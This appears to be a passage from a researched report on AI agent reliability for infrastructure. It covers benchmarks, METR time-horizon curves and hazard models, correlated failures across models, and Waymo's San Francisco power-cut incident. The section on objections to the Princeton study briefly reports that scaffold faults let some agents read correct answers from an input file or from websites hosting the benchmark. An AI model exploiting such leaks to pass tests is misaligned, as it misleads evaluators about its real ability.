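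Most of these tests present one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had agents look after a live online service for 90 minutes while about 60 faults appeared, around six of them active at once. Agents earned equal credit for linking a fault to its alarms, locating its cause and repairing it, and attempting a forbidden action halved their total score. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, below the 67 an agent would have earned by linking every fault to its alarms and locating every cause without repairing any.

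Agents almost never completed a repair in time. The schedule is deliberately harsher than a normal shift, since each fault lasts only 4 to 12 minutes and the agent gets less than two minutes of work at a stretch. Tian and colleagues note that leading agents fix up to 78.5% of faults on an older benchmark with single faults. The difference matters for infrastructure because storms and cascading failures also bring many alarms at once, when operators would most want help.

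Tests on power grids are smaller. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which tries to bring a simulated network back within its operating limits after a disturbance. A power-flow program recalculates the network afterwards, so the agent can't pass by claiming success. The agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases (44%) and roughly halved the total number of violations. Its success rate fell from 62% on a network with 14 nodes to 46% with 30 and 23% with 57. Part of the decline came from a cap on the number of steps, which repairs on larger networks exceeded. National grids have thousands of nodes, so the trend is discouraging, but there were only 13 cases for each size.

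*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) also uses a hidden program to recalculate whether an agent's proposals are physically valid. In the pilot, agents search a 39-node network for pairs of components whose simultaneous loss would overload it. In a planning study like this, an engineer has time to check the answer before anyone acts. There seems to be no comparable public benchmark for language-model agents that control a plant, such as a waterworks or a refinery.

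### Objections to the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues accept that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a public peer-review site, adds that neither benchmark represents a high-stakes field such as health care. The later tests partly address this limitation, since they cover business software, databases, cloud systems and grids, and no agent in them reaches two nines overall.

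The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark and say that another could produce a different reliability profile. Princeton University reports that its GAIA scaffold lacked a software component, which made every task with an Excel file fail until the team fixed it. Other faults let some agents read the correct answers in an input file or find them on websites that host the benchmark. The final results come from the repaired version. *Incident-Arena* ran most models in their developers' own agent software and still found a best pass rate of 64.3%, so weak scaffolding can't explain all the failures.

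Using an AI judge is a more limited problem because it affects only the safety scores. Programs check the other results by comparing τ-bench databases and GAIA answers with the correct ones. For the safety scores, GPT-4o, an older model, decides whether an agent broke a rule and how badly. The reviewer on PREreview objects that nobody has established how reliable this judge is, and the researchers acknowledge the concern. Infrastructure owners, however, would want to trust the safety scores most.

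The same reviewer questions the use of agents' own statements of confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of commercial models have no other practical method, because suppliers do not expose the models' internal signals. That is a fair defence of the test as a measure of what customers get today, though the models might still contain better warning signs.

Equal weighting is harder to defend for a specific use. Robustness scores are close to the maximum and raise the average. Without them, the top agent's overall score would fall from 0.87 to 0.83. The researchers tell users to choose their own weights and look at individual measures. An infrastructure owner should probably ignore the overall score and look at discrimination, severity and outcome consistency.

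Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from accurate enough to make reliability redundant. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 support their argument, since the two models behave very differently despite having nearly equal accuracy.

Their reply also exposes a weakness in using benchmarks to judge whether agents are ready. If researchers replace each test once agents master it, published scores will always be low, however much agents improve. Fu and colleagues say they aimed their tasks at gaps in leading models' abilities. A low score then shows that agents fail certain difficult tasks, but it doesn't show how often those tasks come up at work.

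### What the scores say about routine work

Suppose an agent that handles faults at a water company completes 99.99% of routine jobs and 64.3% of hard ones, as the best agent did in *Incident-Arena*. If one job in 1,000 is hard, the agent would fail on about 0.046% of all jobs, a reliability of 3.3 nines. A benchmark score of 64.3% is therefore compatible with the lower end of the Princeton range.

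Even if the agent never failed at other jobs, the company could reach five nines only if at most one job in about 36,000 were hard. An owner who knows how common hard jobs are can therefore use the benchmark to set a rough minimum for the overall failure rate. The average would also hide the main problem, which is that nearly four in five failures would occur on the hard jobs, and those might include the floods and equipment failures that do the most damage.

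The 99.99% figure for routine jobs is invented, and published tests offer little support for it. The single tasks in *APIFlow-Bench* are short and come with accurate error messages, yet the best result on them was 96.5%, or about 1.5 nines. Those tasks start with something broken, so they are harder than copying a reading into a log. But the result shows that keeping a task short and well specified is not enough for an agent to reach three nines.

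A model's score in one field is also a poor guide to its score in a similar one. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 81% of retail tasks and 50% of travel bookings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of retail tasks and 8% of car-insurance tasks. If a model's success rate can differ that much between two kinds of customer service, its score in either is very weak evidence of how reliably it would work in a substation.

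The benchmarks are also too small to detect 99.9% reliability. Five attempts at each of τ-bench's 26 tasks give 130 results, so a single failure lowers an agent's score to 99.2%. In a statement to NIST, signatories from Princeton University said that no current agent comes close to the range. That is accurate for every kind of task covered here, but nobody appears to have published a test large enough to confirm or refute it for a narrow, repetitive job with fixed commands.

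Reliability engineers would want more evidence than a general benchmark provides. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) asks for a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence from the exact system in use. If the owner changes the model, the instructions or a tool, someone has to retest whatever the change affects. Pan, Hong and Xie would also count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the job to a person. Most of the benchmarks above would mark that as a failure, so an agent that hands over the job could score worse than one that guesses.

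## Will the present rate of progress reach the bar?

Low reliability scores today would matter less if agents were improving fast enough. Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, since reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the linear trend in their scores continued, they write, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the previous one. Getting from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%.

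A straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would take the score past 100%. The score also isn't a success rate, so an agent could come close to 100% while still failing some tasks predictably.

What replaces the straight line matters much more. The date when agents will reach three to five nines varies by years between the alternatives, and under one alternative agents never reach that level.

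### Three curves through the same points

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks now and 90% a year from now. The table projects this trend in three ways. On the straight line, the success rate rises by ten percentage points a year. With constant time per nine, the failure rate halves every year, so each additional nine takes 3.3 years. With a floor, the agent always fails 0.5% of tasks, and the failure rate above that level falls by about half each year.

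| Year | Straight line | Constant time per nine | Floor of 0.5% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 94.9% |
| 3 | Impossible | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| 5 | Impossible | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 10 | Impossible | 99.98% | 99.49% |
| 15 | Impossible | 99.9994% | 99.50% |

Six months into the first year, the straight line predicts 85.0% and the other two curves predict 85.9%. With 130 runs per agent on τ-bench, as in the Princeton study, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so a benchmark of that size can't distinguish the curves while agents score between 80% and 90%. By year 15, one curve has passed five nines, while another has stopped at 2.3 nines.

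If each nine is as hard as the last and developers keep up the same effort, the agent passes three nines in under eight years and five nines in a little over 14, as the middle column shows. If developers put in more effort every year, the nines come faster. Anyone who thinks agents will miss the bar therefore has to argue either that each nine takes a very long time or that later nines are harder than earlier ones.

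### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving until 2022, calls this pattern the "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. By his loose estimate, Tesla got through two or three nines in the roughly five years he was there. That would be 20 to 30 months per nine.

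Public records on self-driving cars provide a test of the idea. California makes companies report how often a test car's software hands control back or its safety driver takes over. Google's cars drove about 1,200 miles per takeover in 2015. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported nearly 30,000 in 2020. That is a 24-fold improvement, or 1.4 nines in five years, which is slower than Karpathy's estimate for Tesla.

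In 2021, Waymo's figure fell to about 8,000 miles per takeover as the company expanded its testing in San Francisco. The cars were driving on a different mix of streets, which changed the software's operational profile, so the drop probably doesn't mean the software got worse. Companies also have some say in which takeovers they report, so the figures are only a rough guide to the pace of progress or the size of the setback.

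The crash record is more encouraging. In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and reported that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo has an interest in that result, and it rests on a small number of crashes, but it suggests that a system built on machine learning can do a dangerous physical job more safely than people.

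Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in one part of the Phoenix area. The 85% reduction relative to human drivers is 0.8 of a nine. The self-driving record supports the march of nines as a description of slow, continuing progress, but it doesn't show that each nine took the same time, because the roads and the effort both changed.

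Developers may be able to improve software agents faster, since they can run thousands of trials overnight without putting anyone at risk. That advantage is smaller for agents that run physical equipment, because a simulator can reproduce many routine pump failures but, like a driving simulator, contains only the rare events that somebody thought to include.

### How errors build up over steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. It has an even chance of finishing when *n* is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). That is 69 steps for an agent that gets 99% of steps right, 693 steps at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%.

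Each extra nine of reliability per step therefore lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. If developers add nines at a steady pace, the length of task that agents can finish grows exponentially. Conversely, a test in which agents succeed only half the time can still provide evidence about very high reliability, as long as it records how quickly the tasks are getting longer.

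That inference depends on how failures are spread over a task. For example, an agent that misreads the instructions at the start ruins the whole task, even if it carries out the remaining steps carefully.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It defines an agent's time horizon as how long a task takes a person when the agent succeeds at it with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours measure the task's difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

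METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the others it relies mainly on expert estimates. Each agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks the result. METR then fits a curve for each agent, which can be written as

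*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The agent's 50% horizon is *h*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the horizon for any success rate:

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful example because METR has analysed it in detail. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. METR states that one correction raises its 80% horizon by 9% to 76 minutes, which implies an uncorrected value of about 70 minutes. At 80%, (1/*p* − 1) is ¼, so (¼)^(1/*β*) must equal 70 minutes divided by 12 hours, which makes *β* about 0.59.

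Both horizons are uncertain. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. The calculations below show how the different models of failure behave and are not precise predictions for Opus 4.6.

### Three models of failure over a task

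The philosopher Toby Ord originally proposed the simplest model, which assumes a constant hazard rate. An agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in the next minute whether it has been working for five minutes or five hours. The same mathematics describes a machine with a constant failure rate, and it is equivalent to *p*^*n* with very small steps. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon, so the horizon works like a half-life.

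Under this model, an agent with a 12-hour half-life should complete 80% of tasks that take 3 hours 52 minutes. Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, so it does much worse on shorter tasks than it would if its hazard rate were constant.

Gus Hamilton replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull distribution, which survival analysts use when risk changes over time. The probability of success becomes

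*p* = e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found *k* significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. At 0.6, an agent's hazard is about a quarter lower after two hours than after one.

Ord accepted the correction because every model departed from a constant hazard in the same direction. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a Weibull curve has an extra parameter and so always fits at least as well as a constant hazard. He also observed that *k* has barely changed over the years. Newer models have improved through changes in *λ*, which lower the hazard by the same proportion at every stage of a task.

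METR's logistic curve also has a falling hazard when *β* is below 1. The table shows all three models applied to Opus 4.6. The Weibull curve passes through both measured points, which requires a *k* of about 0.49.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 70 min | 70 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 15 min | 18 min |
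| 99% | 10 min | 7 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 99.9% | 62 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

At 99.9% reliability, the bottom of the Princeton range, the models' estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000. Ord reports that the two better models differ by more than this example shows. In Hamilton's analysis, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. The logistic curve fits the data only slightly better, and Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and 99.9% horizons must be even more uncertain.

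### How literally to take a horizon of under a second

METR's shortest tasks take people about a second, so the logistic and Weibull values in the bottom row lie outside the data. They therefore don't measure the longest command that an agent can send to a valve with three nines of reliability.

The extrapolation gives implausible results for people. Ord puts their *k* at about 0.37, lower than for agents, so a person with the same 12-hour median horizon would have a 99.9% horizon of about a thousandth of a second. People can read a gauge or press the right button far more reliably than that suggests. Some of their failures in the test presumably came from misunderstanding the instructions or giving up, which have little to do with task length.

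The curve also averages over tasks that are easy for an agent and tasks that are impossible for it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that when a model in METR's data for 26 models attempted one task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with success depending only on the task's length, the figure would have been about 60%.

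This mixture can produce a falling hazard by itself. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a high constant hazard and half have a low one. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks still running after a few hours are mostly easy, and the average hazard has dropped even though no task has become safer. An owner who gave the agent only easy tasks would see much higher reliability than the overall curve predicts.

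Shortening tasks is a less dependable remedy. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes people. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Splitting half-hour jobs into two-minute ones might therefore gain very little reliability on each piece, and the agent would have many more pieces to get right.

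### The case for optimism

Horizons are growing very quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. An exponential fitted the record up to March 2025 much better than the straight lines and hyperbolas METR also tried. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

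The growth rate has also held up well when outsiders reanalysed the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, such as those from ignoring failed attempts or relying on guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

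METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to do the same.

If that is right, the doubling time determines how long each extra nine takes. Under a constant hazard, the horizon has to grow tenfold to cut failures tenfold on a task of fixed length, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days each. Under the logistic curve for Opus 4.6, it has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/*β*), which is about 48. That takes 5.6 doublings, or about 24 months.

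METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, changes these figures to 12–18 months and 20–30 months. The logistic estimate matches Karpathy's experience at Tesla almost exactly, but this is probably a coincidence, since one figure comes from software tests and the other from a loose recollection about cars.

These projections are for software tasks that take a person an hour, and start from Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If these rates continue, agents would complete 99.9% of such tasks by early 2028 under a constant hazard, or by late 2030 under the logistic curve. They would complete 99.999% by mid-2030 under a constant hazard, or by late 2034 under the logistic curve. All of these dates fall within the working life of control equipment that utilities are buying now.

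An optimist could argue that the dates are too cautious. If each additional nine of reliability takes a fixed amount of work, it would arrive sooner if the work sped up. According to a November 2026 METR study mentioned in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Forecasters have also been too cautious before. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but within about two months she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

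The argument is strong for the growth in task length but weaker in the step from there to high reliability. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and nobody has measured whether the trend continues at 99% or 99.9%. An agent that completed 99.9% of one-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 110,000 hours (55 years of full-time work) under the logistic curve, but only about four months of full-time work under a constant hazard. The estimate depends too heavily on the choice of curve to support a firm date.

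The discussion *METR Time Horizons* notes that the 50% and 80% horizons used to grow at the same rate, but that the 50% horizon has recently grown faster. One suggested explanation is that measurement noise has inflated the latest 50% figures. If the divergence is real, *β* is falling, and each further nine will require more doublings than the last.

### Failures on very easy tasks

In METR's data, agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and the logistic curve fits these failures poorly. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks and the agent manages only 90%, fitting that result makes the whole curve shallower.

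METR tested the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results to show a pass on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the fitted curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

With horizons of 9 hours and 2 hours, the formula gives a 99.9% horizon of about 18 seconds instead of 0.4 seconds. An extra nine of reliability would take about 15 months instead of 24. Much of the difference between the faster and slower projections therefore comes from mistakes on easy tasks.

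Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths has a similar but smaller effect. METR's rough correction puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 16 minutes, which would give a 99.9% horizon of about 3.6 seconds.

One of METR's alternative fits accounts for failures on easy tasks by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995. Under this fit, an agent fails at least one time in 200, however short the task. If that limit applied to real agents and never rose, reliability would stop at 2.3 nines, short of the Princeton range. Horizons could still keep doubling for decades, because a 99.5% ceiling hardly affects the length of task that an agent completes half the time.

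METR assumed the 0.5% figure rather than measuring it. It chose the figure partly because some research suggests that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks, and says it did not consider the exact value carefully. In METR's test on held-out tasks, the curve with a ceiling on the success rate predicted results about as well as the ordinary logistic curve, so the data are compatible with a minimum failure rate but don't establish one.

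A floor on one model's failure rate also need not persist in the next. The 0.5% could fall with each generation, in which case reliability on easy tasks would keep gaining nines too. Some of the failures may come from faulty tasks or marking programs, in which case the floor would reflect the test rather than the agent. Reaching the bar depends on whether newer models fail easy tasks less often, and by how much. A 50% horizon provides almost no evidence of either.

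### The latest measurements

By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update as evidence from METR's tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

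A work week is roughly 40 hours, more than three times the horizon of Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 131 days, that increase would take about seven and a half months, so the new result is consistent with the trend since 2023. The result also matches the top of the range that Cotra considered likely for the end of 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, an extra nine of reliability would take about 12 months under a constant hazard and 20 under the logistic curve.

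METR's new tasks also show where progress is weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven rapid gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

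A program can check some infrastructure work, such as whether an agent brought the pressure in a pipe back within its limits. It is much harder to grade a decision about whether to trust a sensor that disagrees with two others, or whether to keep a pump with a strange vibration running until morning. The horizon trend is better evidence for tasks that a program can check.

Agents' recorded results on real work inside AI companies are worse than their results on the benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own researchers use agents. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. All of these success rates are well below one nine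 (90%).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizon charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that by September 2026 the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. The central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the METR-scale figure is 133 and 177 times as long. When he compares the same models instead of using the best available, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

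Naam converted his benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them directly from METR, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. He also lists others' objections, including that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, whose data he mostly lacks, may be far ahead. The gap is still large enough that METR's horizons are a poor guide to the length of job an agent can handle reliably at a company, and presumably at a waterworks too.

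A constant gap between performance on the benchmark and on real work would only delay reaching the bar. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 22 months at the 131-day rate. Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from METR's chart, which is more troubling for the optimistic case. Four months of data from one company are not conclusive, but if the difference persists, agents will reach 99.9% and 99.999% years later than projected.

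Greater consistency doesn't make up for slow progress in accuracy. On repeated business tasks, GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than the older GPT-5.4 but less accurate. Its consistency brings it closer to the 99.9% bar only if the tasks it always fails can be given to someone else.

### Which projections remain open

The straight-line projection is the easiest to discard, because it assumes the last percentage point of failures is no harder to eliminate than any other. Assuming a constant hazard rate is also a poor basis for planning, since it overstates Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon by a factor of more than three. Under that assumption, each additional nine of reliability would take 14 months if time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, which is closer to a best case for that growth rate than to a central estimate.

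Agents may keep gaining about one nine every two years, and if they do, Rabanser and colleagues would be too pessimistic in saying that agents built on language models are not on track. But they give no deadline, and their description is fair for an owner who wants an unsupervised agent within the next two or three years. An owner replacing a control system in the mid-2030s can't rule out agents reaching three nines on well-defined tasks, but has no good reason to count on five.

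Failure rates may also have a floor, and further growth in the 50% horizon won't rule that out. A falling failure rate on simple tasks would be evidence against a floor. If agents failed one easy task in 200 this year and one in 2,000 two years later, reliability would be improving where infrastructure needs it. If they still failed one in 200, they would remain unsafe to leave alone with short tasks, even though they could do much longer ones.

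## Why are the last failures the hardest to remove?

Early in development, most of an agent's failures have ordinary causes that show up in almost any test, so developers find and fix them. A larger share of the remaining failures come from situations nobody tested, mistakes that several agents make together, and people causing failures on purpose. Better models reduce some of these causes far more than others, and this difference will largely determine whether agents keep gaining nines of reliability or their failure rate stops falling.

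### Situations that come up once or never

In a long-tailed operational profile, a few situations make up nearly all of the work, and many others are each very rare. Suppose a waterworks agent takes one action a minute and handles every routine situation correctly, but fails in each rare kind of situation until its developers have seen that kind once and fixed the failure. The table shows a hypothetical tail of rare situations, and its last column gives how long the agent must run before a given kind has a 95% chance of having appeared.

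| Kinds of rare situation | Frequency of each kind | Combined share of actions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 7 months |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 5.7 years |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 57 years |

The agent starts just below three nines. It gets close to four nines after seven months, five nines after nearly six years and six nines after 57 years. Each extra nine takes ten times as much experience as the one before, because the remaining situations are ten times as rare.

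Driverless taxis have had this problem as they have spread. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that over the Fourth of July, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework. In November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company had already changed its software to handle power cuts, but that change did not help with flooding.

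A supplier can pool experience across sites. A thousand waterworks running the same agent would collect 57 years of operating experience in three weeks. Pooling works well for odd sensor faults, which occur independently at each site. It works less well for a severe drought or a regional flood, because a thousand neighbouring sites would all experience the same event.

A better reply is that a general-purpose model can handle some situations it hasn't seen before. If the agent dealt correctly with nine out of ten new kinds of situation the first time it met them, its failure rate would be a tenth as high at every stage. It would start with one more nine of reliability, though experience would still add further nines just as slowly.

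### Failures that happen together

As with the aircraft channels described earlier, a backup adds much less reliability when some failures disable both channels. Suppose each channel fails one time in 100, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause alone disables both channels one time in 1,000, and separate failures that happen to coincide raise the total to about one in 900. An owner who assumed the channels failed independently would expect one failure in 10,000, or four nines of reliability, but would get just under three. A third channel with the same weakness would add almost nothing, because the shared cause would disable all three.

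Engineers can also do this sum with a correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two systems both fail as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures. With failure rates of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the result is again about one in 900.

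In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

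Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, shared failures would make up a growing proportion of the remaining failures as software improves. But individual slips survive too. One programmer used the wrong variable, which caused 1,297 failures in the million tests, and a fault that frequent has a 77% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

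Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Supporters of using several versions criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. They gave the original specification to agents built on models from several companies and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they examined to the programmers' misconceptions.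 If Ron and colleagues are right, an unclear operating procedure could mislead every agent that reads it, whoever built the model.

Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. In the same experiment, single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million tests, while groups of three that voted on the answer averaged 131 failures, a gain of about half a nine of reliability. 68% of the groups never failed. Under the same independence assumption, however, the groups would have averaged only about 0.3 failures.

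Voting among AI systems achieves less of its potential benefit when they are all copies of one model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

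Language models also share errors when they make judgements instead of writing code:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models marking the same items carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independence predicted fewer than one.
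- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model got the same 17 wrong. This was about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted, though 17 cases are too few for a precise ratio.

Buying the second model from a different company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same statements. Using models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the models' judgements were read in another way.

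Those models made many errors, so about half of the overlap was coincidence. At high reliability, coincidences are rare, and correlation accounts for more of the joint failures. If two models each failed on 1% of actions, both would fail on about one action in 270 with a correlation of 0.36, and about one in 370 with a correlation of 0.26. Choosing models from different families would then remove roughly a quarter of the joint failures, assuming that the correlations stayed the same at low error rates, but the rate would still be far above the one in 10,000 expected if the failures were independent.

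An owner can't easily prove that two channels are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

### The San Francisco power cut

Human backup can also fail for every unit at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

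In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had little trouble from noon until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

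City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which matches the remaining 4% of Waymo's stops. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled taxis must refer to stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The same event had therefore also overloaded the hotline, the second way of getting help.

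Waymo's explanation fits the timing, because the cars had handled dark signals all afternoon, but outsiders can't fully check it. The 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate, because Waymo has not published how many of them needed confirmation, and it says some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car. Waymo also said in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address, which is hard to accept given the delayed ambulance.

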